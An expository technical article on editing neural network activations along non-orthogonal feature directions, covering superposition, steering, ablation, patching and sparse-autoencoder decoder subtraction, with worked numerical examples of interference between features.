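# Ablating and steering along non-orthogonal feature directions in neural network activations

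## Feature directions, readouts and interventions

Activation editing changes the values a neural network computes as it runs, without changing the weights it learned in training. Some researchers use it to control a model, for instance to make its answers more cheerful or less evasive. Others use it to find out how a model works, since an internal quantity presumably mattered if removing it changes the output. The usual edit moves the network's internal state along a single direction that represents one concept, in the hope of changing that concept and leaving everything else the same. This hope is easiest to justify when the directions for different concepts are at right angles, but there are good reasons to think that they aren't in large networks.

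### Activations as sums of feature directions

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, typically several thousand numbers long. Attention blocks then carry information between token positions, and feed-forward blocks work on each position separately. Both kinds of block add their output to the existing vector. The vector at a given token and layer is therefore the sum of the token's input embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all blocks so far (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). Researchers call this sum the residual stream. An activation, written h, is the vector at one layer and one position.

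Single entries of h seldom have a clear meaning in a large language model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, looked for meaning in directions instead. Let a feature be some property of the input, such as positive sentiment or a plural subject, that the network represents to some degree. On their account each feature i has a feature direction d_i, and the network adds d_i to the activation in proportion to a coefficient z_i. With m features,

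h = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text. Only the last step, from coefficients to activation, is linear.

How well real networks fit the equation is an empirical question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features networks use are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version looks false. Language models arrange the days of the week on a circle, for example, and the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral. Many cases support the weak version, including sentiment and grammatical number, but it is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it. Lee and colleagues would therefore limit every claim to a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice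 of feature alone can change the result. In an example they cite, other researchers studied a network trained on the board game Othello using linear probes, which are classifiers that work from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Probes for white against black stones were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" were 99% accurate.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that some directions may carry a value, such as the cosine of an angle, rather than the presence of something. Doubling that value to amplify the feature gives a different cosine, possibly one outside the valid range of −1 to 1, rather than a stronger feature. The equation is therefore best treated as an approximation that suits some features, with a leftover term for whatever the directions miss.

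### More features than dimensions

The equation doesn't limit m. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n directions at right angles to one another, and a model with a few thousand dimensions per activation plausibly represents far more properties of text than that. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

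Features with non-orthogonal directions interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is about 0.31. If two neighbours are both present with coefficient 1, the dot product of the activation with the first direction is about 1.31 instead of 1 (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*). Features that rarely occur together rarely interfere, and a nonlinear step such as a threshold can filter out small errors. High dimension also helps, because the number of directions that can be orthogonal to each other within a fixed tolerance grows exponentially with the dimension n.

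Still, some overlap is unavoidable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the lower limit, known as the Welch bound. Among m unit vectors in n dimensions, with m larger than n, some pair must have a dot product of at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))) in absolute value. This limit is 0.61 for five features in two dimensions, but only about 0.016 for a million features in 4,000 dimensions. Each overlap can therefore be tiny, even though every feature may overlap with a great many others.

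### Overlap is not dependence

Non-orthogonality and linear dependence are often treated as the same property of a set of feature directions, but the difference matters for editing. Directions are non-orthogonal if any two of them have a nonzero dot product, and linearly dependent if at least one is a weighted sum of the others. Two directions with a cosine of 0.99 are still linearly independent. Having more directions than dimensions guarantees dependence, so a million directions in a 4,000-dimensional space are dependent even if every pair is nearly orthogonal.

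Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate the independent case with a feature for cats and a feature for happiness. Suppose d_1 = (1, 0) represents cats and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8) represents happiness, two unit vectors with dot product 0.6. A text with cat coefficient 2 and happiness coefficient 1 then has the activation h = (2.6, 0.8). The dot product of h with d_1 is 2.6, which overstates the cat coefficient. But the vector r_1 = (1, −0.75) has dot product 1 with d_1 and 0 with d_2, so its dot product with h is exactly 2, whatever the happiness coefficient. Each activation in this plane corresponds to exactly one pair of coefficients, so no information is lost to the overlap.

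Shi and colleagues analyse three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The vectors sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients does not change the activation, and a text with all three features equally present gives the same activation as a text with none. No vector can read the first feature alone, because d_1 = −d_2 − d_3, so a vector whose dot products with d_2 and d_3 are both zero also has dot product zero with d_1. The coefficients can still be recovered if the features are sparse. If coefficients are never negative and only one feature is present at a time, taking the three dot products and setting the negative ones to zero gives the coefficient exactly. When feature directions are linearly dependent, "the coefficient of feature 1" therefore has a definite value only under some assumption about which combinations of features occur.

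The Gram matrix G, the table of dot products between all pairs of feature directions, shows both overlap and linear dependence. Directions overlap when G has nonzero entries off the diagonal, and they are linearly dependent when G has no inverse. Elhage and colleagues formally define superposition as linear dependence. Shi and colleagues use a broader definition, which requires that each feature overlap with at least one other and that a decoder can recover them all. Linearly independent directions can meet this definition, so a paper that reports superposition has not necessarily reported dependence. Whether directions are dependent also varies with the set being considered. Fifty named directions in a 4,000-dimensional space will nearly always be independent, even if they belong to a much larger collection in the network that is dependent.

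### Writing a feature and reading it

In the cat example, the vector that adds the feature, (1, 0), differs from the vector that reads it, (1, −0.75). A readout vector is a vector whose dot product with the activation gives a value that a probe or a later layer uses. Applied to the sum above, a readout vector r_i gives z_1 (r_i · d_1) + z_2 (r_i · d_2) + … + z_m (r_i · d_m). To read z_i accurately, r_i · d_i must be close to 1, and r_i · d_j must be close to 0 for every other feature j that may be present. These conditions only weakly constrain the angle between r_i and d_i.

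Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which all the feature directions point almost the same way, all the readout vectors point almost the same way, and each feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to its own readout vector. Every coefficient can still be read to within a small error as long as few features are present. The construction adds one large shared vector to every feature direction and a different large shared vector to every readout vector. These two shared vectors are nearly perpendicular, so they contribute little to the dot products. The construction fails if all vectors must have length near 1, and each feature's direction and readout vector then roughly align. We have to measure trained networks to find out whether they are closer to this extreme or to the case where the two align.

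A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes a coefficient for each dictionary entry by taking the dot product of h with an encoder vector, adding a constant and applying a function that sets most coefficients to zero. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient by that entry's decoder vector and adds up the results, plus a constant vector. The encoder vector is therefore used to read a feature from the activation, and the decoder vector to write it back. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the cosine similarity between these two vectors in published SAEs. On the language model Gemma-2-9B, the average was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was well below the Gemma values throughout.

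The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has dimensions, so the decoder vectors are linearly dependent. Each decoder vector is an estimate of one of the network's own feature directions d_i, and the estimate may be poor. Shi and colleagues report work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

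The same split appears with labelled data. Given activations from positive and negative reviews, one candidate for the sentiment direction is the difference of class means, the average positive activation minus the average negative one. Under the linear model, this equals the sum of all feature directions, each weighted by how much its average coefficient differs between the classes. The result lies along the sentiment direction if only sentiment differs, but it also includes some of the length direction if positive reviews tend to be longer. The other candidate is the weight vector of a linear probe trained to separate the classes. The two candidates can differ even when the class means differ in only one feature. For example, if happiness varies widely, and in the same way, in texts with and without cats, the difference of means for cats is (1, 0). The best probe, with little other noise,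 points along (1, −0.75) because that tilt cancels the happiness. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built their directions from means instead of probe weights for this reason.

Sadeghi and Becker tested how much the difference matters in practice, using three language models and a graded family of directions that runs from a probe to the difference of means. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes ranked a random example with the concept above a random one without it 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the difference of means. But steering along the best truthfulness probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering along the difference of means, with the disturbance to predictions on neutral text held equal. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well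 as the difference of means. A direction between the two did better than both, though much of that advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and steering texts matched. So a direction that detects a concept well may steer poorly, and how poorly depends on the concept and the data.

### Steering, ablation and patching

In an intervention, the researcher moves the activation along a vector called the writing vector, which may be a feature direction, a readout vector, or neither.

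Steering changes what a network does by adding a multiple of a writing vector v to the activation h during a run, so that h becomes h + αv. In a simple case, *Negative Before Positive* (2026) took the difference between the mean activations on good-news texts and on a contrasting set, then added it to the residual stream on 50 emotionally neutral prompts. At a strength of +10, between 92% and 100% of the prompts shifted toward positive sentiment, depending on the model. At −10, between 70% and 84% shifted toward negative sentiment.

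Ablation removes something from the activation to test whether the network's behavior depends on it. For example, one might remove the sentiment component from every activation and check whether the model can still label a review as positive or negative. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) ablates a subspace for emotions, which covers several directions, and compares the damage with that from ablating random subspaces of the same dimension. There are several ways to ablate a feature. Liu and Deng set an SAE coefficient to zero, which subtracts that coefficient times the decoder vector. Orthogonal projection removes the activation's whole component along a direction, including any part that comes from other features. Mean ablation, as *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) defines it, replaces what it removes with an average over a dataset.

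Activation patching replaces all or part of an activation with its value from a run on another input. *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives an example involving grammatical number. After "The song the ministers admire" the correct verb is "is", and after "The songs the ministers admire" it is "are". The researcher runs the model on both, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the model's preference moves from "are" to "is". *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) uses the method to find which attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, matter for agreement. Copying a whole activation transfers every difference between the two runs at that point. A narrower variant, directional patching, copies only the component along one chosen direction and keeps the rest of the original activation.

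Researchers who use these methods already try to measure or limit their side effects. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how patching affects verbs and penalises other changes, so an edit that changes "is" to "are" scores worse if it also makes the model prefer a different verb. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) flips grammatical number along a single axis only when the model is about to produce one of a few relevant verbs.

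Such precautions concern the output, but the disturbance begins earlier, in the activation, because the edit changes the value read along any vector that is not perpendicular to the writing vector. In the cat example, subtracting 2d_1 from h removes the cat feature exactly. The value read by r_2 = (0, 1.25), which isolates the happiness coefficient, does not change, but a later layer that reads happiness along d_2 gets a value lower by 1.2. Whether the edit changed happiness therefore depends on whether "happiness" means the coefficient or the readout. An off-target change is a change in either one for a feature other than the edit's target.

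Lee and colleagues stress that showing a feature can be decoded from an activation does not show that the network uses it. Interventions are the standard evidence for use. If ablating a number direction makes a model choose the wrong verb, this suggests that the model relied on number, unless the ablation also lowered the readout of another feature, in which case the model may have relied on that feature instead. The causal conclusions a researcher can draw from editing one feature therefore depend on what else the edit changes.

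## How an edit along one direction reaches other readouts

Simple algebra gives the disturbance that an edit causes within the activation. To edit one feature, a researcher needs two vectors and a number: a readout vector r to measure the feature, a target value c for that measurement, and a writing vector w to move the activation along until the measurement equals the target. Written out,

h' = h + (c − r · h) w, with r · w = 1.

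The condition r · w = 1 only sets the length of w. It ensures that the edit sets the reading to c, because r · h' = r · h + (c − r · h) = c. If r and w are perpendicular, no rescaling of w can satisfy the condition, and moving along w does not change the reading.

These interventions differ in their choice of c. Ablation sets c to zero, mean ablation sets it to an average over a dataset, and directional patching sets it to the reading from another run. Steering with strength α sets c to r · h + α, so r drops out and the edit gives h + αw. SAE edits don't fit this form exactly, because the encoder adds a constant to the dot product and applies a threshold.

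The formula allows r and w to point in different directions. *LEACE* (2023), a method for removing a concept so that no linear classifier can recover it, uses this freedom. To erase the concept, the edit must send w to zero, where w is the difference of class means for a yes-or-no concept. This leaves r free, and LEACE sets it to move the activations as little as possible on average. The resulting projection is generally oblique, meaning that r and w are at an angle, although earlier erasure methods had assumed that it should be orthogonal.

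Now let q_j be the vector along which a probe or a later layer reads some other feature j. Taking the dot product of q_j with both sides of the formula gives the change in that readout:

q_j · h' − q_j · h = (c − r · h)(q_j · w).

An edit along one direction changes another readout by the size of the edit multiplied by the overlap between the writing vector and that readout. The two factors can be wrong for different reasons.

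### Contamination and spill

In the cat example, with d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and h = 2d_1 + d_2 = (2.6, 0.8), happiness adds 0.6 to the reading along d_1. Shi and colleagues call such contributions from other features cross-talk. Whenever r · d_k is nonzero for some other feature k in the text, cross-talk makes the edit too large or too small by an amount that varies from text to text. The edit can also change texts where the target feature is absent. For example, a happy text without cats has h = d_2 and a reading of 0.6 along d_1, so an ablation would subtract 0.6w from h.

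Contamination can also reverse an edit. Suppose the cat feature is at 2 and the researcher wants to hold it at 2.3. Because the contaminated reading is 2.6, the edit subtracts 0.3 instead of adding 0.3. Even with a perfect reading, fixing a feature at one value lowers it in some texts and raises it in others. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) avoids these sign flips by adding the same multiple of a decoder vector to every activation.

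Adding a fixed amount of the writing vector w removes contamination, because the size of the edit no longer depends on a reading. But the edit still spills into another readout q_j whenever q_j · w is nonzero. Fixing contamination does not fix spill, or vice versa, because contamination depends on the readout vector r and the other feature directions, while spill depends on w and the other readouts. For example, reading along (1, −0.75) and writing along d_1 measures the cat coefficient correctly but spills into a readout along d_2. Swapping the two vectors removes that spill, but the cat reading is then contaminated and equals 2.6 again.

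For later layers, the formula is only a first-order approximation. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* measures side effects on the model's output scores and on a fixed panel of later SAE features, neither of which is a linear function of h. For a small enough edit, the gradient of such a quantity with respect to h replaces q_j. For a large edit, the gradient may change as h changes, so the approximation may be less accurate.

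### Dot products and coefficients

Adding one unit along d_1 takes the activation from (2.6, 0.8) to (3.6, 0.8). The effect on happiness depends on whether q_2 is d_2 or (0, 1.25), the vector that reads the happiness coefficient:

| Quantity | Before | After adding d_1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with d_1 (cats) | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Dot product with d_2 (happiness) | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Coefficient of d_1 | 2 | 3 |
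| Coefficient of d_2 | 1 | 1 |

The dot product with d_2 rises by 0.6, while the coefficient of d_2 stays at 1. If every feature's readout vector is its own direction, the Gram matrix G gives the effect of an edit on every readout, because raising coefficient i by δ changes the dot product with d_j by δG_ij. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) use this in *Superposition Without Interference?* to bound the error in a model's output. They compare an ideal output, computed as if one coefficient had changed and the others had been read perfectly, with the output of a model that reads every feature by its dot product. Their upper bound on the squared difference has two parts. The first comes from cross-talk among features already present and exists even without an edit. The second is proportional to δ² times the sum of the squared overlaps between the edited direction and all the others, so doubling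 the edit quadruples this part.

Miller and colleagues then tried to reduce the overlaps by fine-tuning an SAE with 65,536 dictionary entries and penalising overlap between its decoder vectors. They fixed the decoder inside the language model Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it. As the penalty grew, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems held steady and edits to single features became more isolated. In one case, when they swapped the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model rewrote a word problem to be about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer.

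This is decent evidence that overlap between decoder vectors causes some of the side effects, but it comes from a model that the researchers had adapted to the SAE. Differences between encoder and decoder vectors in published SAEs suggest that readout vectors needn't match feature directions in an ordinary network. The relevant dot products are then q_j · d_i, which can be large where the entries of G are small, or the reverse.

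### A third direction in the plane

So far each activation has had one pair of coefficients. Suppose the network also represents formal writing, along d_3 = (0, 1). A plane has room for only two independent directions, and indeed d_3 = −0.75d_1 + 1.25d_2. The text's activation is still (2.6, 0.8), but there are now two ways to write it:

h = 2d_1 + d_2 = 2.6d_1 + 0.8d_3.

The text has either a cat coefficient of 2 and some happiness, or a cat coefficient of 2.6 and some formality. Both descriptions use two features with positive coefficients, so they are equally sparse.

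There are also less sparse descriptions in between. Since 0.75d_1 − 1.25d_2 + d_3 = 0, the coefficients (2 + 0.75t, 1 − 1.25t, t) give the same activation for every number t. If coefficients can't be negative, t must lie between 0 and 0.8, and the cat coefficient can be anything from 2 to 2.6. If they can be negative, the cat coefficient can be any number.

Even when the activation and all three directions are known exactly, removing the cat feature could mean subtracting 2d_1 or 2.6d_1, depending on the description of the activation. The three dot products are still definite, at 2.6, 2.2 and 0.8, and so are the changes an edit makes to them. But the claim that adding d_1 doesn't change the happiness coefficient now assumes that the description stays the same before and after the edit.

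The smallest example of this ambiguity has two features in one dimension. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) analyse features A and B, whose directions are exactly opposite and equal in length. An input with A at 0.3 and B at 0 then contributes the same vector as an input with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3. If the rest of the two inputs is the same, no decoder, however complex, can recover the value of B correctly for both.

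### Why no linear edit can isolate every feature

No readout vector r can isolate the cat feature. It would need r · d_1 = 1, r · d_2 = 0 and r · d_3 = 0, but r · d_3 = −0.75(r · d_1) + 1.25(r · d_2), which equals −0.75 when the first two conditions hold. For example, the cat readout r = (1, −0.75) excludes happiness but picks up formality with weight −0.75, while r = (1, 0) excludes formality but picks up happiness with weight 0.6.

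Writing to activations has the same problem as reading from them. If later layers read happiness along d_2 and formality along d_3, an edit w that changes neither readout must be perpendicular to both directions. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to two non-parallel directions, so any nonzero edit changes at least one of the readouts.

In the general case, with m features in n dimensions, the dot products r_i · d_j form an m-by-m matrix. Isolating every feature perfectly requires ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which would give the matrix rank m. But the matrix is the product of an m-by-n matrix of readout vectors and an n-by-m matrix of feature directions, so its rank is at most n. Perfect isolation is therefore impossible for any choice of readout vectors when there are more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues use the same fact to derive a lower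 bound on the total readout error for uncorrelated features of equal variance.

The rank argument shows that the features can't all have interference-free readouts at once, but a single feature may still have one. A vector r with r · d_i = 1 and zero dot product with every other direction exists exactly when d_i is not a weighted sum of the others. If the plane above were part of a three-dimensional space and one further feature had the extra dimension to itself, that feature could be read without interference, while cats, happiness and formality would still interfere with one another. This requires a special arrangement of directions. When the directions are random and outnumber the dimensions, any n of them span the whole space, so every direction is a weighted sum of the rest.

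A more complex linear edit also can't remove the cat feature without changing d_2 or d_3. Since d_1 = (5/3)d_2 − (4/3)d_3, any matrix P that leaves d_2 and d_3 unchanged must also leave d_1 unchanged.

Samanta and colleagues measured the consequences in small autoencoders that compress 16 features into four dimensions, with A and B again in opposite directions. Before any edit, B's output was higher for a random input containing B than for a random input without it 85% of the time. Removing B's direction from the hidden state reduced this to chance, averaged over 30 models, but also more than doubled the mean squared error for A, from 0.020 to 0.046. LEACE increased A's error by nearly the same amount. Retraining only the output weights and biases to suppress B also reduced B's ranking accuracy to chance, but left A's error unchanged. This method avoids the damage to A by changing how the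 network reads the activation, which still contains B's contribution.

If two directions are not parallel, an edit can remove one and exactly preserve the other. Samanta and colleagues prove that any such edit must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the directions. This minimum is 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6 and about 7 for a cosine of 0.99. The stretching can also magnify parts of the activation that the feature model leaves out, so linear independence may not help much in practice when two directions nearly coincide.

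In practice, researchers usually isolate a feature from a list of other named features, which works as long as the feature's direction is not a weighted sum of the listed features' directions. This does not guarantee isolation from features missing from the list. For example, a researcher who did not know about the formality feature would consider (1, −0.75) a perfect readout for cats.

### What sparsity can restore

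Real texts contain only a few of the features a network can represent, so most of the mathematically possible ways to describe an activation as a combination of feature directions are implausible, and sometimes only one plausible description remains. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives an exact condition based on the spark of a set of directions, which is the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent. A description that uses fewer directions than half the spark is sparser than every alternative.

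Subtracting one description of an activation from a different one gives weights for which the weighted sum of the directions is zero. By the definition of the spark, the number of nonzero weights is at least the spark. The two descriptions together must therefore use at least that many features, so if one uses fewer than half the spark, the other uses more than half.

In the running example, any two of the three directions are independent but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. Only a description with one feature is then guaranteed to be the sparsest, which is why the cat text has two equally sparse descriptions. Random directions in n dimensions have a spark of n + 1, the highest possible value, so in 4,000 dimensions the guarantee extends to any description with up to 2,000 features.

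But learned directions are not random, and computing the spark requires a search through subsets of them. A faster test uses the largest absolute cosine μ between any two directions, and guarantees uniqueness for descriptions with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 features. For a million directions in 4,000 dimensions, μ is at least 0.016 by the Welch bound, so the test can guarantee uniqueness only for descriptions with at most 32 features. If the dictionary contains two exactly opposite vectors, the test guarantees nothing, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that trained SAEs often contain nearly opposite ones. The sparsest description may still be unique when the test fails.

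Even a unique sparsest description can be hard to find, because the general problem is computationally intractable. A standard substitute minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients instead of the number of nonzero ones. *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) studies this substitute for non-orthogonal directions. The two criteria agree when a description is sparse enough, but that guarantee doesn't cover the running example, where two descriptions tie for the fewest nonzero coefficients. The substitute selects cats with happiness, whose absolute coefficients sum to 2 + 1 = 3, over cats with formality, whose sum is 2.6 + 0.8 = 3.4. It would make the same selection if the text were in fact formal and not happy, so the coefficients it returns may not be the network's own.

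SAE encoders estimate all the coefficients in one pass instead of performing this minimisation, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites a proof that they fall short of the best possible recovery. This might explain why SAEs trained on different models don't always find the same features. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well but identify different features as present. They also report that, with dictionaries learned in practice, an activation is about as long as its vector of coefficients for the combinations of features that actually occur. Under some further conditions, this makes the coefficients nearly reproducible from one training run to the next. They set out to establish reproducibility, which is a weaker property than matching the features the network uses.

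Sparsity also helps some decoders much more than others. Shi and colleagues consider two features with opposite directions in one dimension, each independently present with probability p. A decoder that sets negative values to zero explains 89% of the variance in each feature when p is 0.1, and 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear readout explains 50% however rare the features are. Linear readouts do better with more dimensions, but the number of dimensions needed to guarantee a small error grows nearly with the square of the number of features present at once. With sparse optimisation, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of features present.

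A better estimate of the cat coefficient reduces contamination by giving an edit of the right size, but it doesn't remove spill, because q_j · w is the same whichever features a text contains. Adding one unit along d_1 raises the dot product with d_2 by 0.6 even in a text with no happiness in it. An edited activation also may not resemble one that a real text would produce. Subtracting 2.6d_1 from the cat text's activation leaves (0, 0.8), whose unique sparsest description is 0.8d_3. This describes a formal text and includes none of the happiness in the original description.

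## Subtracting a decoder vector

A sparse autoencoder supplies both things that an ablation needs: an estimate of how strongly a feature is present, and a vector to subtract. The researcher runs the model up to some layer, passes the activation h through the SAE's encoder and notes the coefficient z_k of the target feature. The edit subtracts that multiple of the feature's decoder vector d_k,

h' = h − z_k d_k,

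and the remaining layers then run from h'. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ablates several features at once by subtracting the sum of their contributions.

### The reconstruction error

SAEs don't reproduce activations exactly, so h is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error e, which contains whatever the dictionary misses. Setting z_k to zero in the reconstruction and adding e back gives h − z_k d_k. The formula above therefore leaves e unchanged, even though e doesn't appear in it.

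A common alternative replaces h with the edited reconstruction, which drops the error e. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) instead adds decoder vectors directly to the activation, because the replacement can introduce reconstruction error. In the running example, suppose the SAE's decoder vectors for cats and happiness are d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), but its encoder gives the text h = 2d_1 + d_2 coefficients of 2 and 0.9, so that e = 0.1d_2. Ablating cats then leaves d_2 if the error is kept but only 0.9d_2 if it is dropped, so dropping it also removes a tenth of the text's happiness component. Comparing the result with a run on the unedited reconstruction, instead of the original activation, mostly separates the effect of the edit from the effect of dropping e, but later layers then receive a degraded input in both runs.

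Clamping sets the coefficient to a chosen value c instead of zero, while constant steering adds the same multiple of the decoder vector whatever the coefficient is. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes constant steering as a common form of SAE steering. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines zero-ablation, mean ablation (clamping to a fixed average) and steering so that all three keep the error.

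| Edit | Change to h | Change to h when z_k = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | −z_k d_k | none |
| Clamping to c | (c − z_k) d_k | c d_k |
| Constant steering | α d_k | α d_k |
| Zero-ablation with the error dropped | −z_k d_k − e | −e |

### Conditional and constant edits

Zero-ablation changes an activation only where the encoder gives the feature a nonzero coefficient. A typical feature's coefficient is zero on most tokens, so ablating it leaves the activations at those tokens unchanged. Constant steering changes the activation at every token where the researcher applies it, including tokens where the concept is absent.

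A happy text without cats might have the activation h = d_2 = (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder correctly gives a cat coefficient of zero, ablating the cat feature changes nothing. Steering against it by adding −2d_1 moves the activation to (−1.4, 0.8), and the dot product with d_2 falls from 1 to −0.2. A later layer that measures happiness along d_2 would then get a slightly negative value for a happy text. When ablation looks gentler than steering in an experiment, part of the reason may be that it acts on fewer tokens.

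Clamping to a nonzero value also acts on every token, unless the researcher restricts it to tokens where the feature is active. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (2025), which studies a model of three-dimensional shapes, uses such a restriction when it swaps one feature for another. It adds the new feature only where the old one was present, and in the same amount the old one had there.

The size of a conditional edit also varies from text to text, so, as Guo and colleagues point out, the average effect of an ablation depends on whether the large subtractions occur in texts where the output is sensitive to them. Constant steering avoids this complication. A large subtraction can also have little effect. In an example they chose after their main analysis, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating one feature raised this to 0.403,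 while ablating another, whose edit was four times as large, barely changed the probability.

### What the subtraction leaves behind

With the correct coefficients, ablating cats in the running example subtracts 2d_1 from (2.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder instead used the cats-and-formality description, with formality along d_3 = (0, 1), ablating cats would subtract 2.6d_1 and leave (0, 0.8).

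| Quantity | Before | After subtracting 2d_1 | After subtracting 2.6d_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with d_1 (cats) | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Dot product with d_2 (happiness) | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| Dot product with d_3 (formality) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cat coefficient, if the text is happy | 2 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Happiness coefficient, if the text is happy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smaller subtraction sets the cat coefficient to zero and leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly the activation of a happy text without cats. The reading along d_1 is still 0.6 because of the cross-talk that happiness always produces there, which later layers presumably handle in ordinary texts. The reading along d_2 falls from 2.2 to 1.0, as it would if the cats were removed from the text itself. Judged by these dot products alone, the edit would seem to have left some of the cat feature in place and changed the happiness feature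 as well.

The best argument for subtracting a decoder vector is that, if the coefficient and the vector are both right, the edit produces an activation that the network could have computed for a real text. This depends heavily on the coefficient. Subtracting 2.6d_1 is correct if the text is formal, but if the text is happy instead, the edit leaves a cat coefficient of −0.6, which no text would produce if feature coefficients are never negative. An encoder could also output 2.6 without accounting for formality, by taking the dot product with d_1 and not correcting for happiness.

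Running the edited activation through the encoder again shows whether the SAE still detects the feature. Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of h with an encoder vector u_k, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. For an active feature, the new coefficient is z_k(1 − u_k · d_k), or zero if that is negative. It is zero when u_k · d_k is at least 1, but if u_k · d_k is 0.8, a fifth of the original coefficient remains. The subtraction also changes every other feature's value, before negative results are set to zero, by −z_k(u_j · d_k), so features that the researcher left alone can switch on or off. In an SAE that keeps only a fixed number of the largest coefficients, removing one feature can also make room for another. These changes in the SAE's coefficients needn't match the edit's effects on later layers of the model.

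### Misread coefficients

If a feature's true coefficient is z and the encoder returns ẑ, subtracting ẑd_k leaves (z − ẑ)d_k in the activation. Some training methods make ẑ too low on average. For example, training an L1 SAE penalizes the sum of its coefficients, which pulls all of them toward zero, including the correct ones.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage in a small synthetic network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions. He fixed which decoder vectors each SAE used for an activation and adjusted only their coefficients to reduce the reconstruction error. The L1 SAE's coefficients rose by 22.5% on average. Those of a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients and needs no penalty, barely changed. If the adjusted coefficients are right, ablating a typical feature with the L1 SAE would leave about 18%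 of it. In the running example, the encoder would output 1.63 instead of 2, and ablation would leave a cat coefficient of 0.37.

The encoder can also miss a feature completely. Bal's better TopK SAE learned a decoder vector close to the direction of each of the 22 features that the network represented well. For two of the 22, the vector was never active in 500 samples containing the feature, although its cosine with the feature's direction was above 0.999 in absolute value. Each of these two features shared an axis with another feature pointing the opposite way. The SAE learned only one decoder vector per axis, and because coefficients can't be negative, that vector was active only for the feature it pointed toward.

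Ablating either of the two missed features therefore had exactly zero effect. But steering along the negative of the shared vector worked very well for both. For one of them, it raised the feature's output 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. An ablation with no effect therefore doesn't show that a direction is unimportant, because the encoder may never have triggered the edit. Checking whether the feature is active on texts that contain the concept takes a single pass through the encoder.

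It is unclear how common this is in language models. Bal searched a published SAE for GPT-2 small for decoder vectors matching 83 concepts and found seven with a cosine of at least 0.5. One of the seven never became active on the eight texts written to contain its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, and the concept directions, computed as differences of means, may have been inaccurate.

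### Concepts split over several decoder vectors

A dictionary may contain several entries for what a researcher considers one concept. One entry for cats might respond to pets and another to lions, so ablating the first would not affect the representation of lions. Bal compares his own finding with feature absorption, in which a general entry does not activate because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a "cat" entry might not activate on texts about Siamese cats.

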